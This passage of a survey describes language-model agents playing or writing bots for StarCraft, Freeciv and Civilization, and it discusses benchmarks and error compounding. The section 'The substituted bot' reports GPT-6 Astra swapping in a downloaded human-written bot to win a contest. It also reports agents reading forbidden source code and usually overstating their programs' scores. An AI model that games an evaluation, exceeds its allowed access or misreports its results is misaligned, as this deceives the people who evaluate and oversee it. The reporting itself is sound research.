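4. If an order fails, the harness reports the reason in the next prompt. If more than ten enemy units appear, the planner discards the plan and asks the advisers for new ones.

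In an example from 6:32, an order for a Carrier had failed because the player had no Fleet Beacon, the building that Carriers require. The planner adopted one adviser's list almost unchanged but added a Fleet Beacon at the front. This repaired the plan without abandoning it, but the planner didn't remove the adviser's own Fleet Beacon order further down, so the list now had two such orders.

As Protoss against Zerg, HIMA won 92% of its matches at level 5, 84% at level 6 and 82% at level 7, with 50 matches per level. It won 68% at level 8, 20% at level 9 and 16% at level 10, where the opponents cheat. It did far worse with the other races. At level 7, its best win rate against any opposing race was 14% as Zerg and 10% as Terran. Ahn and colleagues suggest that Terran units need more detailed control than the scripts provide.

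HIMA consulted its models only 11 times in a 20-minute match, compared with 636 times for TextStarCraft II. Each round took 22.5 seconds, for a total of about four minutes. TextStarCraft II's calls took more than two hours in total, so its matches must have paused while the models answered. Three-minute plans would need only seven rounds in 20 minutes, so HIMA probably replaced some plans early. When Ahn and colleagues varied the length of the plans, the win rate was highest at three to four minutes. Longer plans were too rigid to deal with immediate threats.

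The rule for discarding a plan is crude, because ten enemy units may be a deadly attack at three minutes and a minor raid at fifteen. The advisers also never see the enemy, so only the planner can adapt their new proposals to the threat.

### When dividing the work helps

HIMA's three advisers did far better than one larger model with 7 billion parameters, which won 20% at level 7 with the same planner. But adding agents wasn't enough by itself, as the level 7 results for other versions show:

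| Version of HIMA | Win rate at level 7 |
|---|---|
| One adviser | 20% |
| Two advisers | 20% |
| Three advisers, by army composition | 82% |
| Four advisers | 70% |
| Five advisers | 75% |
| Three advisers, by speed of development | 40% |
| Three advisers, by opening strategy | 0% |

The differences between three, four and five advisers could be luck, since most versions played only 20 matches. How Ahn and colleagues divided the training matches made a much larger difference. Three advisers that specialized in different openings did no better than one adviser, and probably worse. Website users had labeled the openings inconsistently, so these advisers may have had no clear specialities. Dividing the matches by army composition gave the planner a choice between distinct and complete strategies.

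The planner also has to be good enough to choose among its advisers' suggestions. With the same kind of advisers, a GPT-4o planner won 90% of matches at level 7, while a Qwen3-8B planner won 15%. Changing the small models that served as advisers made almost no difference.

In HIMA, the advisers can't command units, so a bad proposal does no harm if the planner rejects it. In LLM-PySC2 and Brood War Bench, agents acted directly on their own part of the game, so they could lose an army because of a missing or mistaken message. Splitting command among agents is safer when they can work for some time without updates from one another. An agent managing research can often do this, but an agent leading an attack needs to know what the factories will produce in the next minute to time it.

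SAGA combines the two arrangements. A central planner writes a separate plan for each area, such as city production or the army, and specialist agents carry them out. A planner that produces everything in one answer tends to neglect slow investments during an emergency. With separate plans, an enemy attack changes the military plan without automatically overwriting the others. Jin and colleagues found that SAGA had a higher average final score than five other language-model systems, and only SAGA was significantly ahead of all the others in developing its cities. The areas still compete for the same resources, so the central planner has to decide how much each one gets.

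## Having the model write the playing program before the match

Researchers can have a language model write a program before the match instead of querying the model during play. The model tests the program in practice matches and revises it, and the finished program then plays without the model. Players call these programs bots, and people have written them for StarCraft for many years.

In the earlier harnesses, the game received u = f(a, s), where a was the model's order and f was a set of scripts that people had written. Now the model writes f and gives no orders. If pₖ is version k of the bot and Rₖ is the record of its practice matches, the model M produces the next version from both:

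pₖ₊₁ = M(pₖ, Rₖ)

During the match, the final version p picks every order from the observations so far: uₜ = p(o₁, …, oₜ).

### What changes when the model writes code

Having the model write the program before the match almost eliminates delay during play. Brood War updates about 24 times per second, and a bot can give new orders at each update. The model may still answer slowly, but that does no harm before the match starts.

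Malformed commands become rare too. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code that is badly formed or uses a function that doesn't exist, so the model gets the error message before any match. An order can still fail because a unit has died or a building site is blocked, but the bot reads the current game state when it gives the order, so a few lines of code can check for both. A bot also keeps its plan in memory from one update to the next, and a single program can command the whole army without passing messages between agents.

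Other errors end up in the code. The supply rule takes one line and has to allow for almost no delay, but if the model gets the threshold wrong, the bot will hit the same supply block in every match. Scouting takes much more work because the model has to decide in advance when the bot should send a scout, how long it should rely on an old sighting and what each enemy building implies. In TextStarCraft II, a model inferred Roaches from a Roach Warren, but a bot can do this only if its code contains a suitable rule.

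The main new weakness is that no new thinking takes place once the match has begun. If the enemy does something the code doesn't cover, the bot keeps applying rules that don't fit. The model therefore has to find the gaps in practice. If a weakness shows up in a share q of matches, the chance that it stays hidden through n practice matches is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

A weakness that affects one match in five has a 64% chance of not appearing in two practice matches, an 11% chance in ten and a 1% chance in twenty.

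### StarSkirmish

StarSkirmish tests this approach in Brood War. In its October 2026 version, described in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), nine models had one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++. Each model did this five times.

The model starts with a bot that only mines. It also gets the source code of three demo bots, a combat simulator and a program that analyses maps. It can compile its bot, play practice matches and read records of them. When the hour is up, whatever is in the bot's folder becomes the final entry, even if the model's last edit broke it.

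Each finished bot plays 18 matches against each of 13 opponents: ten competitive human-written bots and the three demo bots. All matches are Protoss against Protoss, on three maps. A model's score is the percentage of matches its five bots win.

GPT-6 Astra scored highest by a clear margin. GPT-6.1 Sol came second and cost just over a tenth as much per run. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 effectively tied, with scores between 37 and 39.

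Those scores include matches against the demo bots, whose code the models could read. A bot that beat only the demo bots would score 23. If a model with a score of 38 won all its matches against the demo bots, it won only about 19% of its matches against the human-written ones.

Astra won 7% of its matches (about 19 of 270) against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. No other model did better, although the models could practise against these same bots. McPheeters attributes the low win rate partly to the one-hour limit, but also points out that real bot tournaments are considerably harder than matches on three two-player maps.

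The StarSkirmish bots are hard to compare with models that play live. Swerdlow judged that models from the same families played Brood War no better than beginners, but the bots haven't played against those systems.

### Practice, luck and other benchmarks

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice matches it played against the seven strongest opponents. Astra, Sol and Gemini started playing them early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. Muse Wonder Full, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna rarely or never played them. Claude Fable 5.1 was the exception, scoring 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

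That doesn't prove that harder practice produces better bots, because a more capable model might both write better code and choose tougher opponents. To isolate the effect of practice, researchers would have to assign different practice opponents to the same model.

Results also varied between runs of the same model. Gemini's best and worst runs were 18 points apart, compared with 9 for Astra and 8 for Opus 5.5. Some of this is luck in the matches, since five equally good bots playing 234 matches each would typically have a gap of five to seven points between the best and the worst. Most of the spread for Astra and Opus could therefore be luck, but Gemini almost certainly wrote some bots that were much better than others. Anyone who needs one good bot can run the model several times and keep the best result.

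McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench*, had published the previous version less than three weeks earlier. The two differ in several ways:

| | Version 0.1 (26 September) | Version 0.2 (15 October) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 10 | 9 |
| Coding agent | The same one for every model | Each company's own |
| Reasoning effort | High | The highest available |
| Human-written opponents | 9 | 10 |
| Matches between models' bots | Yes | No |
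| Score | Scaled from Elo ratings | Percentage of matches won |
| Top result | Astra and Opus 5.5 tied | Astra clearly ahead |

An Elo rating estimates a player's strength from results against the other entrants, so ratings from different tournaments are hard to compare. A fixed set of opponents lets McPheeters add new models without replaying the old matches. But because so much changed at once, it is unclear why Astra pulled ahead of Opus 5.5. Version 0.2 appears to be the latest as of early December 2026.

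In version 0.1, the scores correlated strongly with four public coding benchmarks. In version 0.2, they no longer closely tracked Terminal-Bench 4.0, and their rank correlation with the widely reported Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index was only 0.26. They still tracked Vals IOI, a set of olympiad programming problems in C++, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

McPheeters suggests that companies may tune their models for the best-known benchmarks. That is possible, but nine models are too few to show it. With a sample that small, a measured correlation of 0.26 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.8.

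### Compiled Agency

An hour is a short time to write a StarCraft bot. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, set no time limit that the models knew of. They also gave them less to start with: a description of the game, its raw interface and an empty file. Their procedure, Gauntlet, has three stages:

1. A coding agent develops a program in one session. It decides for itself what to test and when to stop.
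2. The researchers save the intermediate versions as well as the final one.
3. They test the final program, and many of the earlier versions, in matches that the agent couldn't use for practice. The program can't query a model while it plays.

In StarCraft II, each final program played 16 matches on unfamiliar maps against the built-in opponent, set to the level the agent had practised against. The table shows the results for two models. A dash means Huang and Xiao report no sessions at that level.

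| Level | Claude Fable 5, average | GPT-6 Astra, wins out of 16 in each session |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | – |
| 6 | 64% | – |
| 7 | 59% | 12, 16, 16 |
| 10 | 0% | 16, 5, 12 |

Astra's programs won 69% of their matches at level 10, the hardest of the cheating levels, while Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, won none at level 7. HIMA, which queries several models during the match, won 16% at level 10. When Astra planned live in *JEV-Star*, the system lost its only match at level 8. Preparation explains part of the difference, because the models in *JEV-Star* hadn't practised, while the coding agents could play unlimited test matches.

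Astra's three sessions at level 10 started from the same instructions, and the gap between 16 wins and 5 is far too large to come from luck in the matches. As in StarSkirmish, the same model can write a much better program on one attempt than on another.

The level an agent practised against also mattered. Astra's best program developed against level 10 won 59 of 60 matches across all ten levels, while the programs it developed against level 7 won at most one match in six at level 10. Even the best program's wins were all against the built-in opponent. Astra's 7% in StarSkirmish suggests that the best human-written bots are much harder to beat, although the game and the time limit also differed.

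Huang and Xiao also used Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on Civilization. In the hardest setting they tried, with one opponent of normal strength, all three of Astra's programs won all 16 matches. In seven other settings, the programs won 74% of the matches that reached a result. They did worse mainly in matches with a second opponent, which had not been part of development.

### How much testing contributes

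For a cheaper experiment, Huang and Xiao wrote a roguelike (a type of dungeon game) and never published it, so no model could have read about it in training. When models had to write a program in a single attempt, without running the game, the best group averaged at most 27% on the final test. Access to the game added between 10 and 78 percentage points, depending on the model. With full access, Astra's programs averaged 98%.

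In one StarCraft II session, an agent used a test to find a problem with fog of war. Its program had won a match, but only after about 35 minutes, just before the time limit. The agent ran the match again, recorded more data, and found that the army had orders to attack but the program's list of known enemy buildings was empty, so the soldiers wandered around the map. The agent added a systematic search by several squads, and the program won the next test in about a third of the time. It later won 14 of its 16 final matches.

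A model playing live might have noticed the army wandering and sent out scouts. The program would have repeated the mistake in every match where the list was empty, but once the agent had fixed the code, the fix applied to every later match.

### Where the testing fell short

In a Freeciv session, five settler units died soon after the program built them. The agent blamed enemy attacks and twice added escorts, which didn't help. It then found a line in the game's log showing that the settlers had disbanded for lack of food. It changed the rule for building settlers, and a new settler survived in a repeat of the match. Despite this fix, the finished program won only 2 of 16 matches.

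More time doesn't guarantee a better program. In one Freeciv session, GPT-5.6 Sol spent about 190 hours and tried about 300 versions, but its final program lost all 16 matches. Two other sessions with the same model and setting ended with 12 and 16 wins. A revision can also break a program that works. In one of Fable's sessions at level 7, wins in the researchers' tests fell from 12 to 0 before recovering to 13.

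Agents often did little testing of the version they submitted. In StarCraft II, Fable typically ran two full matches with the exact final program under conditions it hadn't used before. A weakness that affects one match in five would fail to appear in either match about 64% of the time. In the roguelike, agents ended 91 sessions themselves, and in 65 of those they ran no final test on a new version of the dungeon.

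Perhaps as a result, the agents usually overstated their programs' scores at the end. Of the 21 final claims that Huang and Xiao checked, 18 were higher than the program's real score, although the agents' measurements during development showed no consistent bias. A program may do well on familiar test cases because the agent has adjusted it to them.

To test whether new test cases would help, Huang and Xiao paused roguelike sessions and continued each one twice, once with the old cases and once with new ones. With Fable 5, the new cases led to a better program in all nine pairs that finished, by an average of 12.4 percentage points; three other pairs didn't finish. Opus 5 showed no clear benefit, but most of its programs were already close to a perfect score. Sonnet 5 showed no clear benefit either, and in some sessions it never used the test cases. New test cases can help, at least when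 a program has room to improve and the agent uses them.

Most models also stopped without good evidence that the program was finished. If they hadn't solved the task, they tended to stop after processing a certain amount of text, which varied widely between models but little between games. Astra, however, stopped only after test results suggested success. For StarCraft II, Huang and Xiao count consecutive full-match wins as such a result, but a program that wins only half its matches wins two in a row a quarter of the time.

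### Revising the program between matches

A model can't rethink its strategy during a match, but it can revise its program before the next one. In LLM Skirmish (2026), five models wrote scripts for a simple RTS game based on Screeps, which people play by writing code. Each tournament had five rounds, and between rounds the models could study their results and change their scripts. If a script failed an automatic check, the model saw the error and had up to three attempts to fix it.

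To compare the scripts, the organisers simulated matches between all 125 of them. From the first round to the fifth, the average win rate rose by 20 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 16 for GLM 4.7, 7 for GPT 5.2 and 6 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the results show that even if a script can't learn from a lost match, the model can use the loss to write a better one.

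Gemini 3 Pro's short, aggressive scripts from the first round won about 70% of their matches, but its later scripts won only 15%. It had read more of the earlier match results than the other models before rewriting its scripts, and the organisers suspect that the extra text made the new scripts worse. Longer programs weren't always better. One of GPT 5.2's scripts had 39 helper functions but ranked in the bottom tenth.

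### The substituted bot

On 2 October 2026, GPT-6 Astra replaced its own bot with Stardust during a StarSkirmish contest. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that Astra had been struggling against the other bots when it downloaded Stardust, which Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had created in 2020. McPheeters restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue. Using Stardust was an effective way to win matches, so it wasn't a planning error, but it defeated the purpose of a contest between bots that the models had written themselves. A validator wouldn't have caught the swap, because Stardust's commands are legal in the game. In version 0.2, the models have no internet access.

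Huang and Xiao also found that in 30 of 292 roguelike sessions, the agent read the game's source code even though its instructions discouraged this. Those sessions didn't score measurably better than the others.

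## What the errors show about language-model agents in long tasks

People often argue that language-model agents are bound to fail at long tasks because even a small chance of error at each step adds up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave this argument some support in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), observing that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the single steps. Researchers can test the argument in games because the logs record both the errors and the final result.

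### If every error were fatal

Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The probability of completing n steps without any error is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

In Age of LLM, the turn-based war game, the engine rejected 5.6% of the models' actions, and each player took about 49 actions per match. At that rate, a player would finish about one match in seventeen without an illegal action ((1 − 0.056)⁴⁹ ≈ 0.06). If a single error were enough to lose, a player would need an error rate below 1.4% to have an even chance of surviving 49 actions, and below 0.07% for 1,000 actions.

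In the real matches, a model could make illegal actions and still win. GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches with an error rate of 5.6%. Ricci reports error rates per model, not error counts per match. But at 49 actions per match, GPT-5.5 would have made about 19 illegal actions across the seven wins, so at least one win must have included three or more. If any error had meant defeat, the chance of winning all seven would have been about three in a billion.

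With an error rate of 1.1%, Gemini Pro 3.1 should have played 58% of its matches without an error, about ten times the share expected for GPT-5.5. It won two of its five matches. The samples are tiny and the opponents differed, but the results look nothing like what the formula would predict if a single error were enough to lose a match.

The formula correctly gives the chance of a perfect run. Using it to predict failure also requires assuming that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent, and that the agent can't repair any of them.

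### Repair, cost and shared causes

Let c be the probability that an error is fatal, meaning that it does damage the agent can't repair. If errors are still independent, the chance of avoiding a fatal one is:

(1 − ce)ⁿ

With an error rate of 5.6%, this gives:

| Share of errors that are fatal (c) | 49 steps | 490 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 25% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 76% | 6% |
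| 1% | 97% | 76% |

Making errors ten times less likely to be fatal helps as much as making them ten times rarer. The table also shows that part of the original argument still holds, since an agent whose task becomes ten times longer has to become ten times better at avoiding or repairing errors.

In Age of LLM, most errors probably did little harm to the player. An illegal action wastes only a third of a turn, and the model can correct it on the next turn. Even a mistimed nuclear launch leaves the silo standing, so the player can try again a turn later unless the opponent launches first. Failed replies, such as malformed or late ones, did even less harm. They occurred in 108 of the players' turns, and in 106 of these the model produced a usable reply within three attempts. The engine paused and reran the other two turns.

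The harm from a mistake in StarCraft II depends heavily on when it happens. A worker brings in about 60 resources per minute, so a player who forgets to build one at the 30-second mark has lost nearly 600 resources by the ten-minute mark. Forgetting one just before the final battle makes almost no difference. The formula with c leaves out such gradual losses because it treats each error as either fatal or harmless.

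Errors can also share a cause. Every order to train a unit fails during a supply block, so one late Pylon can produce a dozen invalid commands, and the error count then overstates the number of separate mistakes. Clustering also changes how often an agent has a perfect run. If half of all matches had no errors and the other half had an error rate of 11.2%, the average would still be 5.6%, but about 50% of runs would be perfect instead of 6%.

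Errors that share a cause are also harder to correct. Suppose a second model reviews every order. If it misses 20% of the errors at random, the error rate falls from 5.6% to 1.1%. If it misreads the rules in the same way as the first model, it will approve the same bad orders and the rate will barely fall.

Two agents with the same error rate can therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to finish a long task. The error rate is less useful for predicting which one will finish than how much each error sets the agent back, how often the agent notices and repairs its errors, and whether the errors have a common cause.

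### Beginner-level play and 27-hour software tasks

Models can do well on long software tasks, where they can repair their errors. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models can complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, a length METR calls a time horizon. Yet when models from the same year played Brood War live, Swerdlow judged that none played above beginner level, although matches usually last less than an hour.

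If a 27-hour task took one step per minute, it would have 1,620 steps. Completing it without error half the time would require an error rate of about 0.04% per step, or one error in 2,300 steps. More plausibly, the models make many more errors than that and fix them along the way.

Task difficulty also doesn't seem to simply build up with length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. If every minute of work carried the same small risk of failure, a 30-minute task would be clearly harder than a three-minute one. However, human time is only a rough proxy for the number of steps.

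A model with a time horizon of 27 hours may be reliable only on much shorter tasks. If the risk of failure were constant per hour, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

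The 27 hours are also a rough figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the growth rate of the time horizons barely changes under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put the figure anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours, and even 12 hours is much longer than a match.

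The two kinds of task differ in at least five ways. Writing a bot before the match falls between them.

| | Live RTS match | Software task | Writing a bot beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the world wait while the model thinks? | No | Usually | Yes, until the match |
| Can the model check intermediate results? | Only in part | Often, by running the code | Yes, in practice matches |
| Can it undo a mistake? | Rarely | Usually, by restoring an earlier version | Yes, until the match |
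| Does an opponent respond? | Yes | Usually not | Yes, in practice and in the match |
| Is important information hidden? | Yes, by fog of war | Usually less | Yes, but the model can study the logs |

GPT-6 Astra's StarCraft bots are the best evidence that the setting matters, because the game was the same. They beat stronger built-in opponents than Astra's live planning system did. Astra evidently knew enough about the game, or could learn enough from practice, to do much better than it did when planning during the match.

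This doesn't show which of the five differences matters most, because several change at once. In Beyond All Reason, the best model did far worse than humans even though the game paused for every decision, so pausing alone isn't enough for models to match humans.

Models also do worse on office work when the results are hard to check, even without an opponent or time pressure. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none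 met the standard for an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated in METR's style were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain because the METR-style figures are derived from a general index of model capability and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But METR itself has found that agents perform substantially worse when someone judges the whole result than under automatic tests.

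### Which real jobs resemble which

Fixing a bug in a program with good tests and writing a proof that a computer can check are both much like METR's tasks. The agent can try something, see that it fails and go back, so a moderate error rate mostly makes the work slower and more expensive.

Defending a computer network during an attack is closer to a live match. The attacker keeps moving while the agent thinks, hides what it has already reached and adapts to the defence. Trading in a fast market has the same features. Dispatching ambulances involves no opponent, but time still passes while the agent decides, information is incomplete and delays can't be undone.

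Many office jobs fall in between. An agent that negotiates with a supplier by email has plenty of time to think, but it can't see the supplier's lowest acceptable price or withdraw an offer once the supplier accepts it. An agent that chooses a research direction can change its mind at any time, but it may not learn for months whether the choice was good.

The harness can change whether an agent's errors are reversible. A coding agent can undo a bad deletion if it works on a copy of a database, but may not be able to if it works on the live one. Requiring a person to approve irreversible steps reduces the harm from errors without making the model more accurate, though it also slows the agent down.

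### Red Alert: changed rules, ratings and instructions

Jobs also change while an agent is doing them, because a company revises its rules or a manager gives new instructions. *From Winning to Understanding* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, includes tests of how well models adapt to both kinds of change in the RTS game Red Alert. Six language-model systems play 30-minute matches, giving a limited number of broad orders at long intervals. A program carries out the orders, and it always makes the same moves for the same order in the same position.

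The first test measures how well the models cope with what the abstract calls "rules-as-variable" perturbations. The plain-language summary describes matches against computer opponents with distinct styles, so it is unclear whether the researchers change the game's rules, such as what a tank costs, or only the rules the opponent follows.

If the price of a tank changes, a model that relies on its memory of Red Alert will plan with the old price, while a model that follows its instructions will use the new one. But if only the opponent's style changes, a worse result may just mean that the model doesn't adapt its strategy. To isolate the effect of memory, researchers could run the same match with the familiar rules and with altered ones, state the rules in full both times, and compare the share of valid orders.

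A recent StarCraft II patch changed how many workers and how much supply players start with, but most writing about the game uses the old numbers. This makes the game a natural test of whether a model checks the current rules, because one that plans from memory will mistime its first Pylon. Similarly, an agent that handles refunds may remember a policy that the shop has since replaced.

Some evidence suggests that models can follow rules that are new to them. Ricci keeps the program behind Age of LLM private and generates a new map for each match, so models can't have memorized winning moves. The engine still accepted the great majority of their actions, and hardly any were of an unknown type. However, the prompt contained the complete rules, and the models didn't already know an older version that they could confuse with them.

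In the second test, the six systems play one another and receive Elo-style ratings. The third test measures obedience by giving each model standardized instructions during play, such as to surround the enemy or to keep fragile units at the back. Obedience needs its own score because a model can win while ignoring its instructions or lose while faithfully following a bad one.

No system was best at everything. In the summary's examples, one system manages its economy well but coordinates its fights poorly, and another follows instructions precisely but struggles against opponents who adapt. The second might be the better choice for someone who has to supervise an agent, although a ranking by rating alone would put it lower.

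A single timely instruction may make up for some of an agent's weaknesses, though the evidence here is only an anecdote. Brood War Bench grew out of a version of the game that people could play only through agents. Friends of Swerdlow's who had very little StarCraft experience did surprisingly well at it, and said they had simply asked their agent to attack. The agent had built a small army and carried out the whole attack by itself.

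### Objections to generalizing from games

Much of the evidence, including many of the detailed logs, comes from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. METR's latest estimate is that the time horizon for software tasks doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. The invalid commands in particular may be a poor guide to current models. But newer models still had serious trouble in live play. GPT-6 Astra beat almost every other model in Brood War Bench, but Swerdlow found that it still couldn't defend against simple attacks or build a complex army. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so that finding may soon be out of date too.

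A second objection is that the results depend on the harness. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng et al., 2026) shows that researchers can't correct for this by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. In its tests, language models choose the strategy for one of eight players in the turn-based game Civilization V, and the game's built-in AI carries it out. The model reads either the full report on the game or briefings in which a weaker model has condensed the details.

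| Model | Rating with full report | Rating with briefings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 | 1421 | 1496 | +75 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1436 | 1503 | +67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 | 1398 | −99 |

On the usual Elo scale, a 99-point difference means the stronger side should win about 64% of the time. The briefings may have helped the models that struggled with long reports while leaving out details that Sonnet could have used, though Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

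The harness is a serious problem for ranking models by their strategic ability. It matters less for predicting how an agent will perform at work, because companies also deploy a model together with a harness. Chen and colleagues accordingly rate each combination of model and harness separately. Results from one harness don't carry over to another.

The number of matches is often small. If a system's true win rate is 50%, the result of 18 matches will typically fall within 23 percentage points of it, and the result of 30 matches within 18 points. Getting within five points takes nearly 400 matches. Small samples can't show whether one leading model plays slightly better than another, but they are enough to show the largest gaps, such as the one between humans and models in Beyond All Reason.

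The built-in opponent is also a poor measure of skill, since a system can learn to exploit patterns in its play. GPT-6 Astra's best program beat StarCraft II's built-in AI almost every time, but Astra's bots in StarSkirmish rarely beat the strongest human-written bots.

A wider range of opponents helps, and so does a control without a model. The control player in *CivBench* keeps the default strategic settings and picks technologies and policies at random, while the usual scripts do the rest. It was rated 1339, compared with 1500 for the complete built-in AI. All the language models did better than the control, so their decisions added something to the scripts, but none consistently beat the built-in AI.

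How far skill in a game carries over to other work is also uncertain. StarSkirmish scores correlated with scores on two programming-related benchmarks but had little correlation with a widely reported general index. The individual errors are easier to generalize than the scores. Whatever makes an agent act on an old sighting of an enemy base may also make an agent rely on last week's stock list, even if win rates in the game don't predict performance in other work.

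### Scoring a match by the chance of winning

A win rate counts every loss equally, so it doesn't show how a match was lost. Brood War Bench's charts show that Grok 4.6 was far behind five minutes into its matches. It had an average of 7.4 workers, compared with 14.7 for GPT-6 Astra and 16.7 for Claude Fable, and more than twice as many unspent minerals as either. In one match, GPT-5.6 Terra lost its army and main base, then flew its last building towards a far corner and survived for six more minutes before losing.

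The Red Alert researchers deal with this by recording economic growth, spending, combat losses and how much of the map each model sees. In April 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed combining such measurements into a single estimate of each player's chance of winning, updated every turn. Sports analysts use similar estimates to find the moments that decided a match. The method works as follows:

1. A statistical model learns from finished games how the state of play relates to the eventual winner. Its input consists of 23 measures of technology, policy, economy, military, diplomacy and culture, mostly relative to the other players.
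2. For each turn t, it estimates the probability pᵢₜ that player i will win.
3. The researchers average these estimates over the game, with weights wₜ that give later turns more influence: Pᵢ = Σₜ wₜpᵢₜ / Σₜ wₜ.
4. They divide Pᵢ by the highest average in that game, so the strongest player gets 1.
5. They adjust for the strengths of the different civilizations and combine the results of all games into ratings.

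If a player averaged a 30% chance of winning and the leader averaged 60%, the player's standing would be 0.5 before the adjustment. A plain win rate would give that player zero, the same as a player who never had a chance.

Most language models changed the type of victory they were pursuing between two and six times per game, compared with about 20 times for the built-in AI. They mostly switched when their estimated chance of winning was already low. This is consistent with plan fixation but doesn't prove it, because a player who is winning has little reason to switch.

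Chen and colleagues checked their method and found that its predictions became more accurate as games went on, and that seven statistical models produced very similar ratings, with an average rank correlation of 0.925. The game's own score was a worse guide because it favoured players who won by conquest.

The method can still count a strong position as good play. In 146 of 551 games, the eventual winner wasn't the player with the highest average estimate, sometimes because of a surprise scientific victory. Chen and colleagues correct the standings in these games so that the winner comes first, but leaving out the correction barely changed the ratings. Their estimator also bases each estimate on a single turn, so it may miss the momentum of a war. The hundreds of estimates from each game aren't independent, so researchers still need many games.

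Win probability could also be used to measure the harm from each error. If the estimate is p before a mistake and p′ afterwards, the mistake reduced the player's chance of winning by at most about p − p′, provided that nothing else improved the player's position in the meantime. An invalid order for one more Zealot might have almost no effect, while sending the army into an ambush might lower the estimate by 40 percentage points. The opponent's moves affect the estimate too, so a cleaner test would replay the same position many times with and without the error.

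For StarCraft II, the estimator would have to learn from the complete game state, including what the fog of war hides from the player. Otherwise it could rate a player as safe because the player hadn't scouted the approaching army. It would also need new training matches after a major patch, since twelve workers in the first minute means something different when players start with eight.
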